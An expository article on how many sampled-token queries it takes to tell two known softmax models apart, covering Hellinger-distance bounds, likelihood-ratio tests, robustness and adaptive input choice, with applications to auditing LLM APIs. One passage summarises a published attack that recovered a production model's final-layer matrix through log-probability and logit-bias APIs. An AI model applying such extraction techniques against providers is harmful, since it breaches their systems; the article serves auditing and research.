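# How many queries it takes to tell two softmax models apart from sampled outputs, and why the size of the inputs must be limited

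## The problem: two candidate models and a box that returns one token at a time

A large language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and uses them to draw one token at random. Most people use these models through an API, an interface that takes a prompt and returns text, and they often see only the tokens drawn. Two different models can return the same token for the same prompt, so finding out which one is behind an API requires querying it many times and comparing how often each token appears.

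In *Binary Hypothesis Testing for Softmax Models and Leverage Score Models*, Gu, Song and Yin (2024) answered the question of how many queries it takes to tell two models apart for a simplified kind of model. An observer has complete descriptions of two models and a box that contains one of them. The observer gives the box inputs, sees one random token for each, and must say which model is inside. The number of inputs needed depends on how much the two models' output probabilities differ on the available input that best separates them.

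### Logits, the softmax and the softmax model

The score that a model gives a token is the token's logit. A logit can be any real number, positive or negative, so it cannot serve as a probability directly. The softmax function makes the conversion: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all. With logits z₁, …, zₙ, token i gets probability

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)).

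Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If one token's logit is 1 higher than another's, that token is about 2.72 times as likely, whatever the remaining logits are. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

A softmax model computes logits from an input, applies a softmax to them, and draws a token at random from the resulting probabilities. It computes the logits using a matrix A with n rows, one for each token, and d columns. The input x is a list of d numbers. To get the logit of token i, written (Ax)_i, the model multiplies each entry of row i by the matching entry of x and adds the products.

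Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, "yes", "no" and "maybe", and each input consists of two numbers. Let the rows of A be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and let B be A with its first row changed to (0.8, 0). On the input x = (2, 1), the two models behave as follows.

| Token | Logit under A | exp(logit) | Probability under A | Logit under B | exp(logit) | Probability under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
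| yes | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 1.6 | 4.95 | 0.57 |
| no | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.31 |
| maybe | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

The matrices differ in one entry, but all three probabilities change because the softmax divides by a common sum. On the input (0, 1), both matrices give the logits 0, 1 and 0, so the output distributions are identical and repeating that input would never tell the models apart. Much of the problem is therefore choosing inputs well.

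Gu and colleagues propose the softmax model as an abstraction of the attention unit, a component inside language models that uses a softmax. The final layer of a language model has the same form. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues write a whole model as softmax(W·g(p)), where p is the prompt, g is everything the network computes before its last layer, and W is the last layer's matrix. In the LLaMA models they cite, W has 32,000 rows and between 4,096 and 8,192 columns. The correspondence is loose because the observer of a softmax model sets x directly, while an API user sets only the prompt and the network computes x from it. Two language models also usually differ in g as well as in W.

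### What the observer knows, and what counts as success

The observer knows both matrices, A and B, but not which one the box holds. In each query, the observer submits an input x and sees one token, drawn afresh from the probabilities that the hidden matrix assigns at x. The observer can choose each input based on the tokens seen so far. At some point the observer stops and names A or B.

Restricting each query to one token keeps the mathematics manageable, because each token in a longer reply depends on the ones before it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) limits its theory to the first output token for the same reason.

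Because the observer knows A and B, they can calculate the probabilities that either model would produce at any input. The only thing they don't know is which model is in the box. Statisticians call this type of problem simple binary hypothesis testing, where "simple" means that each hypothesis fixes the probabilities completely. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) defines the problem's sample complexity as the smallest number of samples with which some test keeps its errors within the stated limits. The corresponding number for the box is the query count, the smallest number of queries that lets some procedure name the right model with probability at least 2/3, whichever model is true. The query count ignores computing time, so an input that takes the observer a year to choose still counts as one query.

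The requirement that the observer be right "whichever model is true" excludes the rule of always naming A, which is right every time the box holds A and wrong every time it holds B. In the three-token example, the observer could instead submit (2, 1) once, then name A if the token is "yes" and B otherwise. This rule also fails, because it is right about 67 percent of the time when the box holds A but only 43 percent of the time when it holds B. If the observer submits (2, 1) a hundred times, the expected number of "yes" tokens is about 67 under A and 57 under B. Naming A when "yes" comes up at least 62 times, and B otherwise, is then right with a probability above 80 percent in both cases.

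Any fixed success probability above 1/2 would work in place of 2/3, as Gu and colleagues point out, because an observer can run the whole procedure several times and take the majority answer. The probability must exceed 1/2 because a coin toss achieves 1/2 with no queries. If three runs are each right with probability 2/3, their majority is right with probability 20/27, or 74 percent. More runs can bring this probability as close to 1 as the observer wants, and the number needed grows slowly. Canonne and Rubinfeld (2014), in *Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data*, give a factor of log(1/β), where β is the error probability the observer will tolerate. *Differentially Private Identity and Closeness Testing of Discrete Distributions* (2017) uses 18⌈ln(1/β)⌉ + 1 runs, which comes to 91 for an error probability of one in a hundred and 253 for one in a million.

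### The main result in words

Results of this kind hold up to a constant factor, and three symbols express that:

- A count is O(f) if it is at most some fixed constant times f.
- A count is Ω(f) if it is at least some fixed positive constant times f.
- A count is Θ(f) if it is both O(f) and Ω(f), so that f gives its size up to constant factors.

An input is allowed if its length as a vector is at most some fixed limit E. Without a limit, a single query with an enormous input would be enough to tell apart many pairs of nearly equal models. For each allowed input, each candidate model produces an output distribution. Gu and colleagues measure the gap between the two distributions by the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. If δ is the largest such distance over all allowed inputs, the number of queries needed is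 Θ(1/δ²).

Let δ be the distance by which the best input separates the two models. The observer needs on the order of a hundred queries when δ is 0.1 and ten thousand when δ is 0.01. By the theorem, some procedure succeeds with O(1/δ²) queries, and every successful procedure needs Ω(1/δ²), even if it chooses each input based on everything seen so far. The vocabulary size and the number of weights can affect the count only through δ, so two large models may be easier to tell apart than two small ones.

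### Three kinds of access

The figure of 1/δ² arises because the tester sees only sampled tokens. Auditors call this kind of access black-box. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, submit them and analyse the outputs. It classes access to sampling probabilities as grey-box, meaning a partial view of the inner workings, and uses "white-box" only for full access, including the weights.

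The problem would be much easier if the box returned token probabilities. In the three-token example, a box that reported a probability of 0.67 for "yes" on the input (2, 1) would have to hold A, so one query would be enough. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, though, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found that the log probabilities returned by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for the same prompt varied between requests, so they had to average over repeated requests before comparing anything. Even so, in their tests on open models, averages over ten one-token replies were often enough to detect a single step of further training. An observer who could read the weights inside the box would need no queries.

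The provider decides which kind of access an outsider gets. On OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, each address at which a provider serves a model is called an endpoint. The same study found that 23 percent of the reachable endpoints returned log probabilities, and only for the top 5 to 20 tokens. Several large companies withhold them. Anthropic ignores requests for log probabilities sent through its OpenAI-compatible interface, according to the Chinese edition of its guide, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*. According to an error message quoted in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* on OpenAI's developer forum, reasoning models do not support log probabilities. A method that works on most endpoints therefore has to rely on tokens alone.

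In the formal problem, the observer has the full weights of both A and B but sees only tokens from the box. Auditors of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are in a similar position. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes an auditor who runs the advertised model locally and compares it with an endpoint that returns only text. However, this auditor does not know the second candidate, because a dishonest provider might be serving any model.

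### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

Deciding between two known models is the easiest task for an observer with such a box, because the observer can pick any input at which A and B differ and count the tokens whose probabilities differ there.

Checking whether an unknown model equals a reference is harder, because the unknown model could now be any other model. No finite number of samples can rule out an arbitrarily small difference, so the test can only choose between "equal" and "different by at least some amount". The number of samples needed also now depends on the number of possible outcomes. For a single distribution over n outcomes, Canonne and Rubinfeld give the worst case as roughly √n/ε² samples, where ε is the smallest difference that matters, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. With 32,000 tokens, √n alone is about 180. The test can require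 still more samples if the reference is also available only through samples, a problem statisticians call two-sample testing. Gu and colleagues leave both versions open for softmax models.

Reconstruction is the most demanding task because the observer starts without A or B and must recover the numbers in the hidden matrix. Carlini and colleagues did this for the last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under 20 dollars, recovering the matrix up to a change of coordinates. They relied on APIs that returned log probabilities or let users add a bias to chosen logits, and OpenAI and Google have since modified their APIs to make the attack harder. Someone who has reconstructed a model can compare it with any candidate, but telling A from B does not reconstruct a model, since it only identifies which of two known candidates is in the box.

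### Who has a use for the count

API customers have the most obvious reason to tell two models apart, because a provider can save money by serving a cheaper model than the one it advertises. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 had different output distributions from the weights Meta had released. A customer who suspects a particular substitution, such as a version with its weights rounded to save memory, and has both versions faces something close to the two-model problem. If the suspicion is vague, the customer has to check the endpoint against a reference and should expect to need more queries.

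The owner of a model may want to find copies of it sold under another name. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number, and found that a flagship endpoint under a proprietary brand gave answers statistically indistinguishable from those of an openly released Qwen model. This is strong grounds for suspicion but not proof, because two models can agree on the questions asked and differ on others, as the matrices A and B differ on the input (0, 1).

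Suppose a company confidentially changes its model from A to B. If the company can bound δ for the pair, the theorem's lower bound implies that no outsider, even one who has both sets of weights and chooses every input perfectly, can reliably detect the change with fewer than a constant times 1/δ² queries.

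## How many samples separate two known distributions

If the observer submits the same input every time, the returned tokens are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Call that distribution p if the box holds A and q if it holds B. The observer knows both p and q and wants to find out how many draws it takes to tell which one the tokens come from. Statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1930s, and their answer gives the 1/δ² in the theorem of Gu and colleagues.

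### The likelihood-ratio test

Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, looked for rules that would seldom lead to a wrong decision over many uses, rather than trying to establish whether any single hypothesis is true. Such a rule can reject p when p is true, or accept p when q is true. They compared balancing these errors to a court weighing the risk of convicting an innocent person against that of acquitting a guilty one, and they left the balance to the investigator. The query count is the number of queries needed to keep the probability of each error to at most 1/3.

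The best rule is the likelihood-ratio test. The observer divides each sample's probability under p by its probability under q, then multiplies the ratios. The observer names p if the product is above a chosen threshold, names q if it is below, and tosses a suitably weighted coin if the two are equal. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test can wrongly accept p less often without wrongly rejecting it more often.

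Mao (2022), in *Hypothesis Testing*, gives a short proof. Let x be the whole sequence of samples, and let φ(x) be the probability that some test names q after seeing x. Let φ* be the same function for the likelihood-ratio test, which names q whenever q(x) is greater than c·p(x), for some constant c. Then for every x,

(φ*(x) − φ(x)) · (q(x) − c·p(x)) ≥ 0.

φ*(x) is 1 when the second factor is positive and 0 when it is negative, so the two factors never have opposite signs and their product is never negative. Summing over all x shows that φ*'s probability of correctly naming q exceeds φ's by at least c times the amount by which its probability of wrongly naming q exceeds φ's. So if φ wrongly names q no more often than φ* does, it also correctly names q no more often.

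In the three-token example, on the input (2, 1), each "yes" multiplies the ratio of A to B by 1.16, and each "no" or "maybe" multiplies it by 0.78. The product therefore depends only on the number of "yes" tokens. With a hundred samples and a threshold of 1, the test outputs A when at least 62 tokens are "yes", which is the rule used earlier.

### The smallest possible error

A threshold of 1 makes the sum of the two error probabilities as small as possible. Suppose a test names p when the data fall in some set S and names q otherwise. Its errors add up to

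(1 − p(S)) + q(S) = 1 − (p(S) − q(S)).

The sum of errors is smallest when S contains every outcome that is more likely under p than under q, and none that is less likely. The difference p(S) − q(S) is then the total variation distance, TV, which is half the sum of |p_i − q_i| over all outcomes, so the smallest possible sum of errors is 1 − TV. In the three-token example, TV is 0.094, so no test based on one token can have a sum below 0.906. Naming A exactly when the token is "yes" achieves this minimum.

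The same argument works for n samples if each outcome is a whole sequence, whose probability is the product of the probabilities of its samples. If pⁿ and qⁿ are the two distributions over sequences, the smallest sum of errors is 1 − TV(pⁿ, qⁿ). In principle, the observer could find how many samples are needed by computing TV(pⁿ, qⁿ) for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on until it was large enough. But the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with n, and there is no formula for TV(pⁿ, qⁿ) in terms of the TV for one sample.

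No formula can give the total variation distance (TV) after many samples from the TV of one sample alone, as two pairs of coins show. In the first pair, one coin lands heads with probability 0.50 and the other with probability 0.51. In the second, one coin never lands heads and the other lands heads with probability 0.01. Both pairs have a TV of 0.01 for one toss. After a hundred tosses, the TV is about 0.08 for the first pair and 0.63 for the second.

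*On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) notes that TV alone places the number of samples needed between 1/TV and 1/TV², up to constant factors. For a TV of 0.01, that is between about 100 and about 10,000 samples.

### The Hellinger distance and its product rule

The Hellinger distance H is defined by

H² = 1 − Σ √(p_i q_i).

H² also equals half the sum of (√p_i − √q_i)². Some authors, including Mao, leave out the half, which doubles H². Square roots magnify differences between small probabilities. After taking square roots, the difference between 0 and 0.01 becomes 0.1, while the difference between 0.50 and 0.51 becomes only 0.007. This matches how much evidence a head provides. One head from the rare-heads pair rules out one of the coins, whereas a head from the near-fair pair is only 2 percent more likely with one coin than with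 the other.

The sum Σ √(p_i q_i), which equals 1 − H², is called the affinity of p and q. For two independent samples, each term of the affinity is √(p_i p_j q_i q_j), which is √(p_i q_i) times √(p_j q_j). Summing over all i and j gives the square of the affinity for one sample. In the same way, for n samples,

1 − H²(pⁿ, qⁿ) = (1 − H²(p, q))ⁿ.

Statisticians say that the Hellinger distance "tensorises" and that TV does not.

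Ernst Hellinger introduced the integral behind this distance in 1909, in work on quadratic forms in infinitely many variables. In 1948, Shizuo Kakutani multiplied affinities over infinite sequences of independent observations. If the same events are impossible under both candidate distributions at each step, a product of zero means that the whole sequence identifies its source with certainty. When every observation is drawn from the same distribution, either p or q, the product is zero unless p and q are identical, so enough samples can separate any two different distributions.

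### Why the count is about 1/H²

The product rule describes H for n samples, while the smallest error depends on TV for n samples. Two inequalities connect them:

H² ≤ TV ≤ H√(2 − H²).

Both follow from the fact that the smaller of p_i and q_i, summed over all outcomes, gives 1 − TV, while the larger of the two gives 1 + TV. The smaller of two numbers is never greater than the square root of their product, so 1 − TV is at most 1 − H². This proves the left-hand inequality. For the other one, write each √(p_i q_i) as the square root of the smaller number times the square root of the larger. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

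(1 − H²)² ≤ (1 − TV)(1 + TV) = 1 − TV²,

which rearranges to the right-hand inequality.

To see how many samples are enough, suppose the observer applies the likelihood-ratio test with threshold 1 to n samples. The two errors add up to 1 − TV(pⁿ, qⁿ). By the left-hand inequality and the product rule, this sum is at most (1 − H²)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nH²). Neither error can exceed the sum, so both are at most 1/3 once

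n ≥ ln 3 / H² ≈ 1.1 / H².

To see how many are necessary, take any test whose errors are both at most 1/3. Their sum is at most 2/3, so TV(pⁿ, qⁿ) must be at least 1/3. The right-hand inequality, applied to n samples, then requires

(1 − H²)²ⁿ ≤ 1 − 1/9 = 8/9.

When H is small, ln(1 − H²) is close to −H², so n must be at least about ln(9/8) / (2H²), or 0.06/H².

The number of samples needed is therefore Θ(1/H²). Vallinayagam and colleagues credit this law to a 1986 work by the statistician Lucien Le Cam. Pensia and colleagues say Ziv Bar-Yossef first stated it explicitly as a sample count in 2002, though they think it was probably well known before then.

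The two constants differ by a factor of about 19, so the law gives only the scale of the count. In the three-token example, H² is 0.0047 on the input (2, 1), and the proof shows that 234 samples are enough and at least 13 are necessary. Approximating the number of "yes" tokens by a normal distribution puts the true count at about 20.

### What the two coin pairs cost

For the near-fair pair, H² is about 0.00005, so the proof bounds the number of tosses needed between about 1,200 and 22,000. For the rare-heads pair, H² is about 0.005, and the bounds are 12 and 220. By the 1/H² law, telling the near-fair coins apart should take about a hundred times as many tosses, although TV is the same for both pairs.

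The best tests for these two pairs are simple enough to give exact counts. For the near-fair pair, the observer counts heads and needs about 1,850 tosses. For the rare-heads pair, a single head proves that the coin is the one that can land heads. If 69 tosses produce no head, the observer names the coin that never lands heads with probability 2/3 and the other coin with probability 1/3, which brings both error probabilities down to 1/3.

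The actual ratio at this level of success is therefore 27 rather than 100. The difference comes from the constants that Θ omits, and their effect depends on how much error the observer allows.

### Why Kullback–Leibler divergence cannot replace H

A common alternative measure of the gap between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i).

KL divergence also has a product rule, under which the divergence for n samples is n times the divergence for one. But it is not symmetric, and it is infinite whenever p allows an outcome that q rules out. In the rare-heads pair, the divergence from the coin that never lands heads to the other coin is about 0.01. In the opposite order it is infinite, because only the other coin can land heads. If the number of tosses needed were proportional to 1/KL, the infinite value would imply that almost none are needed, but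 telling the coins apart takes 69.

A softmax gives every token a positive probability, so the divergence between two softmax distributions is always finite, but it can still be a poor guide to how many samples are needed to tell them apart. Suppose we replace the coin that never lands heads with one that lands heads with probability one in a million. The divergence from the 0.01 coin to this new coin is about 0.08. If we lower the new coin's probability of heads to one in a trillion, the divergence rises to 0.22, yet the number of tosses needed hardly changes.

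Mao proves that KL divergence is always at least 2H² in the convention used here, so a small KL divergence shows that many samples are needed. Many samples may still be needed when the KL divergence is large.

Kullback–Leibler divergence applies instead when the observer fixes the permitted probability of wrongly rejecting p and collects more and more samples. By the Chernoff–Stein lemma, the smallest achievable probability of wrongly accepting p after n samples then falls roughly as e^(−n·KL(p‖q)). The infinite value makes sense here. If p is the coin with a 0.01 chance of heads and q is the coin that never lands heads, an observer who accepts p only after seeing a head will never accept it wrongly.

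### How the count grows as the permitted error shrinks

Let δ be the permitted probability of each error. The proof above, with δ in place of 1/3, shows that ln(1/δ)/H² samples are enough and, for small H, that about ln(1/(4δ))/(2H²) are necessary. As δ shrinks, the ratio of these two numbers approaches two, so the required number of samples grows in proportion to ln(1/δ). Each thousandfold reduction in δ adds a fixed number of samples.

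The following table shows how many tosses the best test needs for each pair of coins. The figures for the near-fair pair are approximate after the first row.

| Required success probability, whichever coin it is | Tosses for 0.50 against 0.51 | Tosses for 0 against 0.01 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 percent | 7 | 4 | 1.75 |
| 2/3 | 1,850 | 69 | 27 |
| 99 percent | 54,000 | 458 | 118 |
| 99.9999 percent | 226,000 | 1,375 | 164 |

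These counts are also well below what the observer would need if it ran a 2/3-reliable test many times and took the majority answer. For a 1 percent error, the formula quoted earlier gives 91 runs. With the near-fair coins, that is about 168,000 tosses, compared with 54,000 for a single likelihood-ratio test on all the data. Majority voting discards evidence because it counts a narrow result in one run the same as an overwhelming one.

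The law fails in the first row of the table, where the near-fair pair has an H² a hundred times smaller but the two counts are nearly equal. Pensia and colleagues study this case, which they call weak detection, when both hypotheses are equally likely at the start. If the permitted error is (1 − γ)/2 for small γ, the count lies between γ²/H² and γ/H², up to constant factors, and some pairs of distributions reach each end of this range. The constants hidden by the Θ therefore change a great deal as the required success probability approaches 1/2.

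### Unequal errors and unequal starting beliefs

An observer may care more about one error than the other. A customer who plans to publicly accuse a provider of swapping models will want false accusations to be very rare, and may accept missing some real swaps. When the limits on the two errors differ, H² alone no longer determines how many samples are needed. The number also depends on which distribution has the stricter limit.

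Suppose the observer of the rare-heads pair may misjudge one coin at most 10 percent of the time and the other at most 0.1 percent of the time. If the stricter limit applies to the coin that never lands heads, about 230 tosses are enough, because an observer who waits for a head before naming the other coin never misjudges this one. If the stricter limit applies to the coin that sometimes lands heads, the observer needs about 680 tosses, because only a long run without heads can rule that coin out.

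A similar difference appears when the observer initially considers one hypothesis unlikely. Let α be the starting probability of the less likely hypothesis, and let δ be the permitted average error, weighted by the starting probabilities. An observer who always names the likelier hypothesis is wrong with probability α, so samples are needed only when δ is smaller than α. Earlier results place the number of samples needed between ln(α/δ)/H² and ln(1/δ)/H², up to constant factors. These bounds are far apart when α is tiny and δ is a tenth of it.

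Pensia and colleagues closed the gap, up to constant factors, for every pair with H² at most 1/8 and every δ at most α/4. Their formula depends on how δ compares with α:

- **δ between α/100 and α/4.** The count is roughly the observer's initial uncertainty about the hypothesis divided by the average information in one sample, both measured as in information theory. Equivalently, it is the inverse of 1 − Σ p_i^(1−λ) q_i^λ, where p is the less likely hypothesis and λ = ln 2 / (2 ln(1/α)). When α is 1/2, λ is also 1/2 and the expression becomes H². As α shrinks, so does λ, and the expression treats p and q less and less alike.
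- **δ between α² and α/100.** The count is ln(α/δ) times the count for an easier problem, which has a larger α and a permitted error of a quarter of that α.
- **δ below α².** The count is ln(1/δ)/H², as it is for equal starting probabilities.

The proof for the middle range also shows that splitting the samples into batches and combining the batch results is nearly optimal in that range. The paper then shows that a problem with two separate error limits reduces to one with starting probabilities, so the formula covers both.

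For the rare-heads pair, the observer can need several times as many tosses depending on which coin is unlikely at the start, even though H is the same. To get an average error ten times smaller than α when the unlikely coin is the one that never lands heads, the observer needs 917 tosses if its starting probability is one in a thousand, and 1,604 if it is one in a million. When the unlikely coin is the one that sometimes lands heads, 230 tosses are enough in both cases.

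### When some of the samples are corrupted

So far, we have assumed that every sample comes from exactly p or exactly q. In practice, the observer may know p and q only approximately. For example, GPT-4.1 returned unstable log probabilities, so any list of its token probabilities would be slightly wrong. A box might also occasionally return a token from some other source.

The ordinary likelihood-ratio test can fail badly under these conditions. With the rare-heads pair, a single head makes the ratio either zero or infinite, so one corrupted toss can decide the outcome. In 1965 Peter Huber proposed limiting each sample's influence by setting a ceiling and a floor for its ratio, and proved that, with the right limits, this clipped test is the best possible.

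Suppose corruption can move the true distribution a TV of up to ε from p or q. Huber's test is the ordinary likelihood-ratio test for the hardest pair to tell apart, with one distribution within ε of p and the other within ε of q. The sample count is still Θ(1/H²), with H measured between those two. For the rare-heads pair with ε = 0.0025, the hardest case has heads probabilities of 0.0025 and 0.0075. H² is then about seven times smaller than without corruption, so the count is about seven times larger. For the near-fair pair, the same corruption increases the count about fourfold. At ε = 0.005, both pairs become impossible to tell apart, because corruption can give the two coins the same probability of heads.

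Vallinayagam and colleagues studied how the count changes as corruption rises from zero to this breaking point. They prove that an ε below 2H²/9, in the convention used here, changes the count by at most a constant factor. That allows corruption of about one toss in 900 for the rare-heads pair, but only about one in 90,000 for the near-fair pair.

Beyond this safe range, a small change in ε can have a large effect. Their example has three possible outcomes, with these probabilities:

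| Outcome | Under p | Under q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 − 10ε | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 + 8ε | 1/2 |
| 3 | 2ε | 0 |

Without corruption, seeing outcome 3 proves that the samples come from p, and this outcome provides most of the evidence. Corruption at level ε can make outcome 3 equally likely under both hypotheses, which leaves only the small differences in outcomes 1 and 2. The number of samples needed is then on the order of 1/ε². With slightly less corruption, outcome 3 remains informative and far fewer samples are needed. If ε is one in a million, reducing the corruption by a tenth makes H² about 158 times larger.

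Because of such jumps, Vallinayagam and colleagues consider it unlikely that any simple formula in p, q and ε gives the number of samples needed. They also find that the kind of corruption matters little. If ε is allowed to change by a factor of slightly more than two, the number is the same up to constant factors whether corruption adds foreign samples, selectively removes genuine ones, or does both, and whether or not it depends on the whole data set.

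The jumps also make it risky to guess the level of corruption. An observer who overestimates it may collect far more samples than necessary but will still get a reliable answer, while even a slight underestimate may make the test useless. Vallinayagam and colleagues construct pairs of distributions for which the two error probabilities of such a test add up to nearly 1 as the number of samples grows, which is no better than ignoring the data. An observer who knows only a range for the corruption should set the clipping limits and the number of samples for the top of that range.

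## Choosing the inputs: why repeating the single best query is enough

An observer who can choose the inputs can vary them from query to query. A fixed plan lists all the inputs in advance, while an adaptive plan chooses each input after seeing the earlier tokens. A fixed plan is an adaptive plan that ignores the tokens, so the best adaptive plan is at least as good as the best fixed one. With two known models, the best adaptive plan is better by at most a constant factor.

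### Two earlier results on adaptive choice

Herman Chernoff's *Sequential Design of Experiments* (1959) considers a scientist who wants to know which of several hypotheses is true and pays for every observation. After each result, the scientist either stops or picks the next experiment. Chernoff's rule is to assume that the hypothesis that currently looks most likely is true, and run the experiment that would then build up evidence against its rivals fastest. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this speed, because it is the average amount that each observation adds to the log-likelihood ratio. Chernoff proved that, as the cost of an observation shrinks towards zero, no procedure can do noticeably better than this rule under one hypothesis without doing much worse under another.

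Suppose an observer with two candidate models can use only two inputs, u and v, and each returns "yes" or "no".

| Input | "Yes" under A | "Yes" under B | H² | KL(A‖B) | KL(B‖A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.042 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| v | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.042 | 0.37 | 0.10 |

The Hellinger distance is the same for inputs u and v. But if A is true, evidence for A builds up 3.7 times as fast on v as on u, and if B is true, evidence for B builds up faster on u by the same factor. Chernoff's rule is therefore to submit v while the outputs so far favor A, and u while they favor B. When the permitted error is very small and A is true, this rule needs on average about 27 percent of the queries that repeating u would need.

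That saving depends on the freedom to stop early. In *Discrimination of Two Channels by Adaptive Methods and Its Application to Quantum System* (2009), Masahito Hayashi studied the case where the number of queries is fixed in advance. A channel is a device that takes an input and returns a random output whose probabilities depend on the input. An observer has one of two known channels and must work out which it is by using it n times, choosing each input based on earlier outputs if they wish. The smallest possible error falls exponentially as n grows, and Hayashi proved that adaptive choice does not increase the exponent. This holds whether the observer wants both kinds of error to be small or keeps one below a limit and minimises the other. Repeating a single well-chosen input achieves the best exponent, although the two goals may call for different inputs.

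A softmax model is a channel from x to a token, so both results apply to the box. But they cover the case where the error shrinks towards zero, while the query count only requires the observer to be right two-thirds of the time.

### The theorem and its easy half

Gu and colleagues prove that telling A and B apart takes Θ(1/δ²) queries, where δ is the largest Hellinger distance between A and B over all inputs of length at most E.

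O(1/δ²) queries are enough if the observer always submits the input that maximizes the Hellinger distance between the two models' output distributions. Such an input exists because the distance changes continuously with x and the allowed inputs form a closed ball. The observer can look for it before sending any query. Repeating this input turns the problem into telling two fixed distributions apart, so by the 1/H² law the likelihood-ratio test succeeds after about 1.1/δ² queries.

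In the three-token example, suppose inputs may have length at most √5, the length of (2, 1). The best input is about (2.10, 0.77), where H² is 0.0048. The proof guarantees success after 229 queries with this input, compared with 234 with (2, 1).

### Why no adaptive plan does much better

The other half of the theorem must cover every plan, including ones that change the input after each token. The proof compares transcripts, which are the sequences of tokens y₁, …, y_m that the box returns over m queries. Let P be the probability distribution over transcripts when the box holds A, and Q the distribution when it holds B.

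Consider the last query. Once the first m − 1 tokens are known, the plan determines the last input. Whatever that input is, it is an allowed one, so the squared Hellinger distance between the two models' distributions for the next token is at most δ². In terms of the affinity, which is 1 − H²,

Σ √(P(y_m | y₁…y_{m−1}) · Q(y_m | y₁…y_{m−1})) ≥ 1 − δ²,

where the sum runs over all possible last tokens.

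The probability of a whole transcript is the probability of its first m − 1 tokens times the probability of the last token given those. The affinity of P and Q therefore splits in the same way. Summing over the last token first gives a factor of at least 1 − δ² for every possible history, so

affinity after m queries ≥ (1 − δ²) × affinity after m − 1 queries.

The same step applies to query m − 1, then to query m − 2, and so on back to the start, where there are no tokens and the affinity is 1. The result is

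1 − H²(P, Q) ≥ (1 − δ²)^m.

Since (1 − δ²)^m is at least 1 − mδ², the squared distance between the transcripts is at most mδ². Each query adds at most δ² to it, however the observer chooses the input.

To turn this into a number of queries, Gu and colleagues first set aside the case where δ is at least 0.1. There 1/δ² is at most 100, so the lower bound is only a constant and needs no proof. For smaller δ, if the observer makes at most 0.01/δ² queries, the affinity of the transcripts is above 0.98 and their total variation distance is at most 0.2. Success requires a distance of at least 1/3, as in the single-input proof, so the observer needs more than 0.01/δ² queries.

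The constant 0.01 can be raised to about 0.06 by using the sharper inequality between H and TV from the single-input case. This is the same constant as for an observer who never changes the input. In the three-token example, even an adaptive observer needs at least 13 queries.

Repeating the best input gives a transcript affinity of exactly (1 − δ²)^m, so no other plan can achieve a larger Hellinger distance H between the two transcripts. Another plan may still produce a smaller error with the same number of queries, because H determines the error only up to constants.

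The proof assumes a fixed number of queries and a plan without randomness, but both assumptions can be relaxed. If the observer tosses coins to choose inputs, the argument applies to each possible sequence of tosses. If the observer stops whenever the evidence looks strong enough, we can cut the procedure off at ten times its average length and make the observer guess. The procedure reaches this cutoff at most one time in ten, so a success probability of 2/3 remains at least 0.56, and the lower bound holds with a smaller constant. Stopping early, as Chernoff's scientist does, therefore cannot change the 1/δ² scaling at a success probability of 2/3.

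### What the proof requires of the box

The lower bound applies beyond softmax models. It requires that each token depend only on the current input and the model in the box, and that no allowed input separate the two models by more than δ. Gu and colleagues state the same theorem for leverage score models, in which the input rescales the rows of a matrix and the output is a row drawn according to its importance. They omit the proof because it is so similar to the one for softmax.

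The theorem therefore also covers complete language models. The allowed inputs can be any list of prompts, and the output can be one token or an entire reply. Only δ changes, to the largest distance that any prompt on the list produces.

Repeating the best prompt helps only if each answer is a fresh draw. Some services store replies and return the stored copy when the same prompt arrives again, so repeats would add no information. The observer would then need different prompts that separate the models almost as well. Prompts that produce half the largest distance between the models' output distributions would require about four times as many queries.

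### The hidden constants can change which input is best

Because the 1/H² law holds only up to a factor of about 19, the input with the largest Hellinger distance may not be the one that needs the fewest queries. Suppose only two inputs are available. On the first, "yes" has a probability of one in a trillion under A and 0.01 under B. On the second, the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.57.

| | First input | Second input |
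|---|---|---|
| H² | 0.0050 | 0.0025 |
| Queries for 2/3 success | 69 | about 38 |
| Queries for 99 percent success | 458 | about 1,100 |

An observer who follows the proof would repeat the first input. But if being right two times in three is enough, the second input needs only about half as many queries as the first, even though its H² is half as large. At 99 percent reliability, the first input needs less than half as many queries as the second. An observer who has enough computing power should therefore calculate the error probabilities for several promising inputs at the required reliability, and use H only to narrow down the choice.

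### Finding the best input

Finding the best input can take a lot of computation. Every softmax model gives all tokens the same probability on the zero input, so H is zero there for any pair of models. H rises as x moves away from zero in most directions, and it can have several peaks.

Even in the three-token example, H has two peaks. A and B differ only in how the first coordinate of x affects the logit of "yes", so H is zero whenever that coordinate is zero, and one peak lies on each side of this line. The higher peak is at (2.10, 0.77), and the lower one is near (−1.95, −1.09), where H² is only 0.0019. A search that starts on the lower peak's side and always moves uphill ends at that peak, and the observer then needs about two and a half times as many queries as at the higher one.

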